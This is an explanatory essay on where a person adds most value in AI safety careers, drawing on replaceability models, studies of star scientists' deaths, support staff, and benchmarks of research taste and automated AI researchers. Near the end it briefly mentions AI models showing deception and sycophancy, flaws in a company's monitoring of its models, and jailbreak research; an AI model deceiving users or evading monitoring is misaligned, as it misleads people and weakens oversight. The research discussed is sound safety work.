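The first people to work on a problem can pick the most valuable projects, and later arrivals have to take what is left. Suppose the value of each kind of work grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it. One more person's contribution is then proportional to the importance of the work divided by the number of people already doing it. If technical research is five times as important as policy work but has four times as many people, an extra researcher adds only 1.25 times as much as an extra policy worker.

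Such gaps would nearly close if everyone went where they could add most, but people don't move that freely, and training programmes push them towards particular kinds of work. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek reviewed roughly three years of published writing on hiring by people in the field. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She guesses that the number for policy and governance fellowships will be in the mid-hundreds, and she found few programmes for people going into operations. If she is right, the value of one more junior researcher is probably falling faster than the value of one more operations manager.

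More people in one role can also make another role more valuable. MATS, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others limited how many juniors organisations could hire, even when they had the money. Suppose each supervisor can manage four juniors, and a field has ten supervisors and 60 juniors looking for work. Only 40 juniors can start, so a 61st would add nothing, while an eleventh supervisor would let four more start. With 20 supervisors, the field could manage 80 juniors, so it would benefit from another junior but have nobody for another supervisor to manage.

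A role's importance therefore depends on who else is available, and an estimate from a few years ago may be badly out of date.

### What employers and funders say they need

In 2025 and 2026, AI safety organisations mainly wanted experienced people. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers wanted people who could lead work in engineering, research, communications or policy without much supervision. Respondents to the survey of 38 leaders, which put chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, also had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), one to three years of policy experience was often enough.

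Funders say they are short of staff too. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, although they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, probably the field's largest funder, wrote that if the organization isn't doing something people want, that's probably because its staff haven't had time to think about it.

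The people making these statements have something to gain. A funder that describes its own staff shortage is also advertising for applicants, and BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own course. The sources also aren't independent of each other. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, guided its interview report and was the main source for 80,000 Hours' article on overlooked roles. Zurek warns that her review relies heavily on a few organisations, including MATS, and that she found almost nothing recent on what policy organisations need.

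Job advertisements are a partial check, because employers post them to fill actual vacancies. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, about half of the 349 leadership posts called for management skills and about a third for operations, while fewer than one in ten called for research. Almost half of the posts at leading AI companies called for information security, which the surveys mention much less. These figures support the claim that organisations want managers, but they don't show how much good a manager does compared with a researcher.

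The research organisation Rethink Priorities came closer to putting a value on hires in its *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which asked leaders of organisations that support the effective altruism movement how much money would make up for leaving a post empty. The average answer was $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one, about five times as much. Few of these organisations work only on AI safety, and individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Some respondents said the questions were too hard. The survey also didn't compare research posts with operations posts.

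No source here gives a figure for the relative value of research and operations roles in AI safety. The woman with two offers will have to make her own estimate, and the evidence gives her little reason to start by assuming that one role is much more valuable than the other.

### Replaceability

Personal fit compares someone with the average entrant, but what she adds by taking a job is her output minus the output of whoever would otherwise have had it.

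Suppose 20 people apply and the employer can tell exactly how good each would be. If ability follows a bell curve, the best applicant is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the second-best is 1.41 above. If output is log-normal, the same numbers apply to its logarithm. The table shows typical results when the average applicant's output is set to 1.

| Distribution of output | Best | Second-best | Value added | Value added as a share of the best person's output |
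|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.93 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 12% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.4 | 1.95 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 3.93 | 2.48 | 1.45 | 37% |

The best applicant is almost equally good in the first two rows but adds more in the second, because the runner-up is further behind. Even in the last row, the runner-up would have produced nearly two-thirds as much as she does.

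A larger applicant pool can make the top candidate easier or harder to replace, depending on how performance is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. As more people applied, the gap between the best two applicants shrank under a bell curve but grew under a log-normal with a wide spread, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional. In the example above, going from 20 applicants to 100 would reduce the value added from 0.23 to 0.18 under the bell curve, but raise it from 1.45 to about 2.2 under the log-normal when σ is 1.

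80,000 Hours found that the gap stayed about the same at a σ of 0.4, which is close to Jørgensen's estimates for programmers. So for programming jobs, someone may learn very little from the number of applicants about how replaceable she would be. The number does affect her chance of getting the job. Someone two standard deviations above the average has only about a 10% chance of being the best of 100 applicants.

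The gap between the last person hired and the next applicant is smaller when an employer hires several people at once. One organisation that told 80,000 Hours its candidates seemed about equally good was hiring ten people. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. People who narrowly get into a large intake are therefore easy to replace, even in a field with a few exceptional performers.

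Applicants may also differ less than in these examples, because people who would be very bad at a job rarely apply and the most able may be looking for more senior roles.

Employers also misjudge applicants. Suppose their assessments are about as accurate as structured interviews, with a correlation of 0.42 between the assessment and the logarithm of later output. With σ at 1 and 20 applicants, the first choice would then typically produce about 21% more than the runner-up, instead of 58%. She would be the better of the two only about 56% of the time. The rest of the time she would keep out someone who would have done better, which is a version of what Kokotajlo and Oprea call crowding out.

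The leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed valued their first choice above their second by $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. Each figure is almost a third of the stated cost of leaving the post empty. That is close to the 37% in the last row of the table, where the employer makes no mistakes, so the leaders may be too confident in their choices. They have often seen what their first choice achieved but have to guess how their second would have done.

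### What happens to the runner-up?

So far we have assumed that the runner-up produces nothing after losing the job. If she finds other useful work, the person hired instead adds more than the difference between their output in the job.

Suppose three equally important jobs are open to four people, who would produce 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of research in any of them. The top three take the jobs and produce 9 units in total. Without the best person, the other three would take the jobs and produce 6. She therefore adds 3 units, although she produces only 1 more than the runner-up, because the person left without a job is the weakest of the four. If that person does something useful elsewhere, the best person adds more than 3.

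This chain works only if people who lose out find other jobs quickly. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a report based on 25 interviews, experienced professionals described spending hundreds of hours trying to enter the field. One went through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A runner-up who gives up after such a process may take her skills to another field.

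The same report describes 670 applications for one post, and a hiring manager who routinely found at least 20 seemingly qualified people per round. Yet some posts stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. Someone who takes a job that 20 people could do almost equally well is easy to replace. But if the employer would rather leave the post empty than hire the runner-up, the person who accepts it adds everything she produces, at least until the employer would have found someone else.

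For the woman with two offers, these details could matter more than her fit. Suppose her fit is 2 in operations and 1 in research, and the runners-up would leave the field if not hired. If the runners-up have a fit of 1.2 in operations and 0.9 in research, she adds 0.8 in operations and 0.1 in research, so research would have to be eight times as important to be the better choice. But if the runner-up in operations has a fit of 1.8 and the research post would otherwise stay empty, she adds 0.2 in operations and 1 in research, so operations would have to be five times as important to be the better choice. She can't observe the runners-up, but she can ask each employer what it would do if she turned the job down.

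## What do very productive scientists do to the output of collaborators and support staff?

A researcher who makes her colleagues much more productive contributes more than her own papers show, and the same may be true of the person who runs her laboratory. The woman with two offers might therefore do more good by running operations for an outstanding scientist than by becoming an average scientist herself.

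### Why simple comparisons fail

Scientists who work with star researchers publish a lot, but good researchers tend to choose one another. Suppose two able biologists would each write six papers a year whoever they worked with, while most of their colleagues write two. If the two team up, each appears to have tripled her output by finding a good partner, although neither writes more than she would have anyway.

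Another problem, which Waldinger (2009) points out in *Peer Effects in Science*, is that a new laboratory can make everyone in it more productive, so colleagues' output can rise together even if none of them helped the others.

He and several other economists have avoided both problems by studying people whose collaborators suddenly died or lost their jobs, for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. These people's output should fall afterwards if the lost collaborator had been improving their work, and stay the same if able people had merely chosen to work together.

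### What happens when a star dies?

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. Each had published with about 47 other members of US medical faculties. The paper matches nearly all of these co-authors with similar scientists whose own star co-author was still alive. It then compares the two groups' publications before and after the death, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

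After a star died, co-authors' weighted output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, partly because they could no longer write papers with the star. Excluding those joint papers, the fall was about 5%, with a margin of error from 1% to 10%. The gap took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of closing, which counts against grief as the main cause.

Few of these co-authors had worked closely with the star. The typical co-author had written one paper with the star, and on average their last joint paper had appeared nine years before the death.

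Co-authors lost no more output when the star had recently sat on a grant review panel, or had worked with people who did, which counts against the explanation that stars help their friends get grants. Former students and people at the same institution didn't lose more than others either. Similarity of subject mattered more. Output fell by about 17% among the quarter of co-authors whose papers shared the most subject keywords with the star's, compared with 6.5% for the rest. (The 12.2% given in the paper's text is roughly the extra loss for the closest quarter.) Co-authors also lost more if the star's work was very highly cited, but not if the star had unusually large grants.

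Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors' main loss was the star's ideas. The pattern fits that conclusion, though chance could explain either of the last two differences.

A 5% loss across 47 co-authors adds up to the output of about two and a half of them. The stars had published about 140 papers each, only 1.6 times as many as the average co-author, so a star's effect on other people's output could be larger than the star's own output. The estimate of the total loss is rough, with a margin of error from about a third of one co-author's output to four and a half times that co-author's output. It also leaves out anyone who gained from the death.

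### Helpful stars and lone wolves

Some productive scientists read their colleagues' drafts and others never do. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) studied 149 immunologists who died, and classified them by their output and by how often other scientists thanked them in the acknowledgements of a leading immunology journal. He measured the quality-weighted output of their co-authors, excluding papers written with the immunologist who died.

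| Oettl's name for the type | Own output | Often thanked | Deaths | Change in co-authors' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | High | Yes | 35 | −16% |
| Maven | Average | Yes | 28 | −14% |
| Lone wolf | High | No | 17 | +8%, could be chance |

The changes are relative to what happened after the deaths of 69 immunologists who were neither very productive nor very helpful. Co-authors' work suffered about as much after a maven's death as after an all-star's, although mavens published only about half as many papers as lone wolves. Co-authors published about as many papers after a helpful scientist's death as after an ordinary one's, but the quality was lower, with the later papers appearing in less-cited journals and receiving 22% to 27% fewer citations.

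Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of help, since people may thank a journal's editors in the hope of favours. Oettl tried leaving out papers in that journal, and separately anyone who had served on its editorial board, and the results hardly changed. The small number of lone wolves is a more serious limitation. There were only 17, so the 8% gain is very uncertain, and the data are also consistent with a loss of about 6%.

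Help with ideas seems to matter most. Co-authors' output fell by about 15% more after the death of a scientist whom colleagues often thanked for advice or criticism than after other deaths. The difference was 10% for scientists thanked for supplying materials such as cells and antibodies. Oettl suggests that co-authors can eventually find another supplier but have more trouble replacing a good critic.

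For technical help, the fall was about 4% and could be due to chance. This doesn't show that technicians hardly matter, because the people who died were scientists who had also given technical help, and the margin of error includes a loss of 17%, more than the estimate for advice.

The mavens are encouraging for someone who wants to be useful. Their publication records weren't exceptional, but their colleagues' work got worse without them. Someone who is average by the usual measures could have a fit well above 1 if we counted her help with other people's papers.

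### Colleagues down the corridor

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. By the end of 1934, physics had lost 13.6% of its researchers, chemistry 13.1% and mathematics 18.3%. Waldinger tracked the remaining scientists at all 33 universities until 1938.

He found no sign that scientists became less productive when they lost good colleagues in their own department, even colleagues in the same specialty. But when scientists lost a co-author of average quality, their output fell by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Output fell only among those who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years.

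In the American data, by contrast, people who had not worked with the star for years lost nearly as much output as recent collaborators. Perhaps the results differ because the American stars had died, while dismissed scientists who found posts abroad could keep publishing, and their former collaborators in Germany could still read their new ideas.

Junior researchers seem to depend more on the people near them. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty greatly affected how PhD students fared, but had no effect on professors. It attributes this to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university.

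*Why Stars Matter*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, studied university departments that hired a star scientist. The existing staff did not become more productive overall. Those who worked on subjects related to the star's produced more, but those who worked on unrelated subjects produced less. The departments benefited mainly by recruiting better people afterwards, especially if they were in the middle of the rankings.

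Most of those better recruits would presumably have worked somewhere else, so the department gained more than science did. Similarly, if a well-known researcher makes it easier for her AI safety organisation to hire, the field gains much less when the new staff come from other safety organisations than when they come from outside AI safety.

### Teams of inventors

Stars are unusual, so the effect of ordinary collaborators on each other also matters. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used US tax and patent records to study the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared these co-inventors with those of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors who had lost a collaborator earned 4% less, or about $7,000 a year, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower.

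Other inventors at the same firm were, if anything, slightly more likely to have a job and to patent after the death, perhaps because it left them more resources or a chance of promotion. The death had no clear effect on people who had worked with the inventor's co-inventors but never with the inventor. So the loss came from the end of a particular working relationship.

Jaravel and colleagues say the survivors lost team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge useful only with a particular partner. Most of the lost patents were ones the pair would have invented together, and the number of other patents by survivors fell much less. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together longer or more recently. Jaravel and colleagues take this as evidence that partners learn to work together over several projects, and that a good match at the start is not enough.

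Evidence from bankruptcies, which break up teams without a death, supports the same conclusion. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their firm went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive.

Jaravel and colleagues' data also allow a rough test of what junior people do for senior ones. The researchers divided inventors into quarters by earnings three years before the death, and measured how much the survivor's yearly earnings changed.

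| Earnings of the inventor who died | Survivor in the bottom quarter | Survivor in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −$2,652 | +$902 |
| Top quarter | −$6,566 | −$7,037 |

When a low earner died, high-earning partners had no detectable loss of earnings. The margin of error rules out an average loss of much more than $1,200 a year, which is under 1% of the average inventor's earnings. The other three figures are much less certain, but partners at all earnings levels seem to have lost a lot when a top earner died.

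This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to be indispensable to a star, but it doesn't show that junior partners contribute little. A firm can usually hire another junior inventor, so the surviving senior inventor loses only what the replacement can't provide. Earnings may also understate the harm, since a well-paid senior inventor can have an unproductive year without a pay cut.

*Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024), which also uses inventors' deaths as evidence, suggests that young collaborators may be valuable because they have learned more recent technology. Young people often earn less, so grouping collaborators by earnings could hide this contribution.

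### Do stars keep rivals out?

Studies of co-authors leave out people whom a star scientist might have discouraged. To include them, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at everyone who published in a star's field.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It used a program that compares papers by subject to find the small fields in which each star had recently published, then compared these with similar fields whose stars had lived. After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra papers from non-collaborators had fully made up for the collaborators' lost papers.

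The 20.7% is much larger than the 5% to 8% in *Superstar Extinction*, but it counts only papers in the star's field. The smaller figures count everything the collaborators published, and some collaborators had probably moved to other subjects.

Most of the new papers came from scientists in other fields, not from the star's existing competitors. They addressed central questions in the star's field but drew on different earlier work. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

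Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants and journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders entered mainly after the deaths of especially accomplished scientists, which suggests that outsiders had not wanted to compete with them. The stars' collaborators may have restricted entry, since fewer outsiders came in where the surviving collaborators were a close group or held positions that gave them power over funding or publication. The economists describe some of this evidence as only suggestive.

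Avoiding a star's field can be sensible, since she may soon solve the problem anyway. But the success of the newcomers' papers suggests that some fields had gone without useful ideas while the star was alive. Alternatively, scientists have to cite somebody, so the newcomers may have received some of the citations that would have gone to the star's next papers.

The newcomers also gave up other work. If they had been equally productive in their old fields, their move only shifted output from one field to another. So the deaths show that a star can change who works on a subject and how, but we can't tell from them whether science as a whole was better or worse off.

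Adding up the co-authors' losses overstates a star's value. The lost output equaled that of two and a half co-authors, but other people's papers took its place in the star's fields. Biomedical research has a very large workforce that can fill such a gap. A small field like AI safety might have to wait longer for someone to replace a lost researcher's ideas, although it might also have fewer outsiders whom a star could deter.

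### What do support staff do for a star?

A star scientist usually runs a laboratory, and the people in it help produce the papers she is known for. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022) argues that professors at prestigious universities publish more largely because they have more junior researchers to work with. A paper that a professor writes with her students adds to everyone's count, but a professor with a large group accumulates papers from all its members.

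In *Bringing the lab back in*, Conti and Liu (2015) studied laboratory staffing using the full staff lists that the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept from 1966 to 2000. The lists cover 119 heads of laboratories and 5,694 other people. In a typical year, a laboratory had about 14 members. Conti and Liu tested which kinds of staff were associated with more papers, and which were associated with papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. They treated papers in those journals as breakthroughs.

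| Staff | Link with total papers | Link with breakthrough papers |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs with their own fellowships | Strong | Yes |
| Postdocs without fellowships | Strong | None found |
| Graduate students | Slight | Yes |
| Technicians | None found | Yes |

The most surprising result is that laboratories with more technicians had more breakthroughs but did not publish more papers. Perhaps the most ambitious experiments, unlike the work behind a routine paper, need someone who can run difficult equipment reliably for months.

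The study can't establish that the technicians caused the breakthroughs. A laboratory head who was already close to a major result might have found it easier to get money for a technician. The laboratory heads were also some of the best-funded biologists in the world, so a technician might have made more or less difference in an ordinary laboratory.

Conti and Liu warn that using author lists to work out the size of a laboratory can lead to severe errors. Some of the people missing from those lists are thanked in the acknowledgements. For example, one paper Oettl quotes thanks two helpers for "expert technical assistance". Someone who orders supplies or manages the budget may not be named in either place.

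The job of staff scientist, a permanent research position that doesn't involve running a group, is becoming more popular with young researchers. But *Staff scientists in the workforce*, published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, says that little is known about how laboratories that employ staff scientists compare with others in cost and output.

There is even less evidence about research managers and operations staff. The closest is Benson and colleagues' finding that sales teams did better under managers who had often made sales jointly, which may not apply to researchers. The example of the star analyst who lost days without his old assistant shows that good support can save days on one task, but not how often such tasks come up.

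### What does a star do for support staff?

None of these studies measured whether technicians or operations managers get better at their jobs by working for a star. Even if they don't improve, their work can be more valuable when they do it for a star. Suppose a technician's repairs save a researcher 100 hours out of 2,000 a year. The time saved is worth a tenth of a paper if she writes two papers per 2,000 hours, and a whole paper if she writes twenty.

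So a star, like a larger team, makes a support role more important without raising anyone's personal fit for it.

Learning is a separate benefit. The evidence on PhD students in Germany suggests that beginners gain from having good scientists nearby, and Oettl's results suggest that they should look for one who gives advice. Someone who takes a support job hoping to become a researcher should care more about whether the star will read her drafts than about how much the star publishes. An operations manager without such plans might reasonably work for a lone wolf, as long as the research is useful and the two can work together.

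### Ten per cent of ten

People often justify support roles with a simple multiplication:

extra output = the star's output × the proportional increase

If a researcher produces ten times the average and an assistant raises her output by 10%, the assistant adds as much as one average researcher produces (10 × 0.1 = 1). Both the tenfold difference and the 10% increase need checking.

Few researchers produce ten times the average output. The first three rows of the table use the figures for physicists with long careers. The last column shows how much an assistant would have to raise a researcher's output to add as much as one average researcher produces.

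| Researcher | Output (mean = 1) | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by papers | 2.4 | 42% |
| Top 1% by papers | 4.0 | 25% |
| Top 1% by citations | 7.2 | 14% |
| Ten times the average | 10 | 10% |

Since past records include luck, the researcher's future output will probably be somewhat lower, and the increase would have to be larger.

A laboratory head's record also includes her staff's work. If she has a staff of 14 and publishes ten times as much as someone who works alone, her laboratory's output per person is two-thirds of the lone researcher's. Raising the laboratory's output by 10% takes much more work than helping one person, because it means making 15 people more productive.

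The other number, the 10% increase, is close to some of the measured effects. Losing a collaborator lowered output by 5% to 17% in most of the studies above. But those collaborators were fellow scientists and inventors who often contributed ideas. The two results closest to a support role are the 4% effect for technical help, which could be chance, and the finding that high earners had no detectable loss when a low-earning partner died.

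Those results may still understate how much support staff contribute, for the same reason that the results on junior inventors' deaths did. They measure the loss that remains after people have found a replacement or learned to cope, not how much worse off a researcher would be with no help at all.

Counting hours is another way to estimate the increase. Suppose a researcher works 50 hours a week, 30 on research and 20 on hiring, budgets and reports. If an operations manager takes over ten of the 20 hours and the researcher spends them all on research, her research time rises by a third, from 30 hours to 40. That would be enough in every row of the table except the first. But if she already has good support and spends 46 hours on research, the manager could add at most four more, an increase of 9%.

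Output may not rise in proportion to hours, because the extra hours could come at the end of a tiring day or go to another committee. An assistant who needs a lot of supervision also takes up some of the time saved. Still, the example suggests that how a researcher spends her week can matter as much as how brilliant she is.

Raising the output of 20 average researchers by 5% adds as much as one more average researcher would, and so does a 5% increase for one star who produces as much as all 20. Someone's contribution is the total output of the people she helps, multiplied by the percentage she adds to it. One star is easier to help if the work takes a fixed amount of time per person, such as arranging travel or editing grant applications, while a team is easier if the work benefits everybody at once, such as fixing a shared computing system. Helping a team is also less risky, because the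 work keeps its value if one researcher leaves.

### Taking a job beside a very productive researcher

Replaceability applies here too. Suppose the woman with two offers would raise the star's output by 15%, and another operations manager would have raised it by 10%. She adds only the difference, 5% of the star's output. If the star produces four times the average, that is 0.2 of an average researcher's output.

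Team-specific capital changes this over time. If the pattern among inventors holds here, partners become harder to replace as they learn to work together, so she might be worth much more to the star in her fifth year than in her first. She should be wary of taking such a job for only a year. But knowledge of one person's habits and projects is of little use elsewhere, and it would lose much of its value if the star moved or they fell out.

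She should also ask whether the star helps other researchers. Oettl's results suggest that extra time for a helpful researcher also benefits that researcher's collaborators, provided some of it goes to their work. Extra time for a star who rarely helps others may produce only more of the star's own papers. If the star dominates a small field, a larger output might also discourage people with different ideas, though nobody has tested this in AI safety.

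Suppose the operations job is with a researcher who produces four times the average and spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on administration. A typical operations manager would take over five of those hours, which would increase the time spent on research by 25% and add the output of one average researcher. The woman with two offers would take over eight hours, which would increase research time by 40% and add the output of 1.6 average researchers, 0.6 more than the typical manager. If she took the research job instead and the runner-up would have been nearly as good, she might add only 0.1 more than the runner-up, so operations would be the better choice.

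The answer changes if the same researcher already has a capable assistant and spends only four hours a week on administration. Taking over all four would give the researcher 40 hours for research instead of 36, an 11% increase, and add about 0.44 of an average researcher's output. If the research post would otherwise stay empty, the woman would add more than twice as much by filling it, even as an average researcher. Before accepting the operations job, she could ask the researcher to go through last month's calendar with her and mark the tasks somebody else could have done.

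## What is known about unequal output in AI safety, where AI agents now do part of the work?

There seems to be no published count of how AI safety papers or citations are divided among the field's authors, so the woman with two offers has had to rely on figures for physicists, programmers and sales staff. The closest count, by Ahmad and colleagues, covers AI research in general and stops in 2017, before most of today's safety research existed.

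### What former trainees have published

Training programmes at least keep track of their alumni. MATS places about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors, and its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports the fellows' later publications. In the six oldest cohorts, 53 of 199 people, just over a quarter, had no publications, and each cohort's median was between one and three.

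The 26 people in the oldest MATS cohort averaged 41.7 citations, or about 1,080 between them. MATS doesn't report what share of these the most-cited people received, so one person might have most of them, or several might have similar numbers. Newer cohorts have had too little time to publish and be cited. Six months after the newest one finished, 12 of its 87 fellows had published.

An earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, asked people from the first four programmes what they were doing in 2024. Only 46% answered, and 78% of those were working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the people who didn't answer were doing. Of those who answered, 68% had published something about alignment, most often a post on the online forum LessWrong, which many citation counts leave out.

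### What mentors think of them

Mentors also rate the fellows. In an unsigned analysis of how it selects people, MATS (2026) reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts. A fellow whose work is worth ten times the average can therefore score at most about 1.4 times the average. This means the ratings can be used to rank fellows, but not to tell whether the value of their work has a heavy tail.

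Mentors' ratings are also hard to predict. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, although its text gives a figure below 25% for all three. Those shares correspond to correlations of 0.28 to 0.58. Each analysis included only 55 to 67 people, so some of the fit is probably due to chance. But MATS had already turned away most applicants, and ratings are harder to predict among the similar people who remain. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards.

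Mentors score four things: skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between two scores. Mentors probably form a general impression of someone and let it affect every score, because commitment correlated with technical skill almost as closely as the technical scores correlated with one another. The average is therefore an unreliable estimate of ρ, the correlation between a person's abilities in different roles.

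Other measures of the same fellows correlate weakly, if at all. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and between −0.04 and 0.04 with the number of later papers. Either these measures reflect different kinds of merit or they are mostly noise.

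### Why citations don't measure reduced risk

Even a complete citation count for AI safety would leave out much of what matters. One researcher might publish a way to trick chatbots and be cited by 500 later papers. Another might find a flaw in a company's system for monitoring its models, which the company fixes without telling anyone. The second researcher would get no citations for this work but could easily have prevented more harm.

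In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) used how quickly papers gain citations as a measure of research taste, which includes the ability to choose good projects. They suspect that this measure is flawed.

Mistaken work can be cited too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many tasks in which neither people nor AI systems reliably notice errors. A set of results could look convincing and still contain a critical mistake. If those results persuaded a developer to trust an unsafe model, the work that earned the researchers their reputation would have increased the risk.

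### Can experts recognise good safety research?

If citations are a poor guide, expert opinion is the obvious alternative. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how far experts agree. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 safety research proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, scored it alone, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores.

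The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Tossing a coin would give about 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues describe a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but discussion did not raise agreement overall, and part of the rise comes from dropping the opinions people were less sure of. Only the confident opinions people held after discussion clearly beat chance, and they made up 65 of the 353 comparisons at that stage.

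We can turn agreement into a correlation. If two people's opinions of the difference between two proposals have a correlation of c, and both follow a bell curve, they prefer the same proposal with probability

1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

Agreement of 53% therefore means a c of about 0.09. If each opinion is the proposal's true quality plus an independent error, c is the square of the correlation between one opinion and the true quality, so that correlation would be about 0.3. The sample is small enough that the correlation could also be zero.

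For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. A stricter count, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance. So experienced people can recognise some large differences in quality that models mostly miss. But the 77% applies to the clearest cases, and a newcomer's proposal will usually not be one of them.

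The judges had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a LessWrong reader of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The proposals also all came from one model, so they may have been more alike than real projects are.

More time would settle only some of the experts' disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 37% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text, ambiguity about the question, or not knowing earlier work. They attributed another 44% to different expectations about what would work, or different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Nobody carried out the projects, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right.

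MATS has tried a test of research taste on its applicants. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations as people they would take, compared with 12% of those whose answers fell below expectations. But MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that a ranked applicant had outscored an unranked one only about 63% of the time. The rankings are again mentors' opinions of applicants, not measures of their research results.

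*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to measuring results, because it has people choose experiments and then runs them. Its 24 human experts all had the same computing budget and the same AI system to write their code, so differences between them should come mainly from their choices. The best attempt at each task served as the human standard. Some tasks had as few as two people, though, so the study is much better for comparing humans with machines than for estimating how far the best researchers exceed the median.

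Safety researchers may differ enormously in how much risk they reduce, but if experts can hardly tell good plans from mediocre ones, their expected output differs much less. The woman shouldn't give up research just because one person thought her proposal ordinary.

### What automated researchers can already do

AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now do some AI safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted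 30 ideas covering seven of the faults.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get there.

The agents did not necessarily have better ideas. They tried roughly 150 methods per fault, while the researchers proposed about four and couldn't test or revise them. If every idea on both sides had been equally likely to be the best, the agents would still have had about an 80% chance of winning on all seven faults.

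Using agents makes it affordable to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and of a researcher at $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that train the models, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

The experiment also gives limited evidence of how unequal human ideas are. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model on every safety test and left its general abilities intact. The scoring exaggerated the differences because it multiplied the results of several tests together. An idea that helped on all but one test scored zero, much like a paper that fails at one of Shockley's hurdles.

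Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The agents may not need an experienced person to choose their direction when existing tests can measure the fault. However, frontier laboratories may have stronger researchers than the 28 in the study, and many safety problems have no such tests.

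Agents do worse on the wider range of tasks that come up in a company, which OpenAI tracked in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

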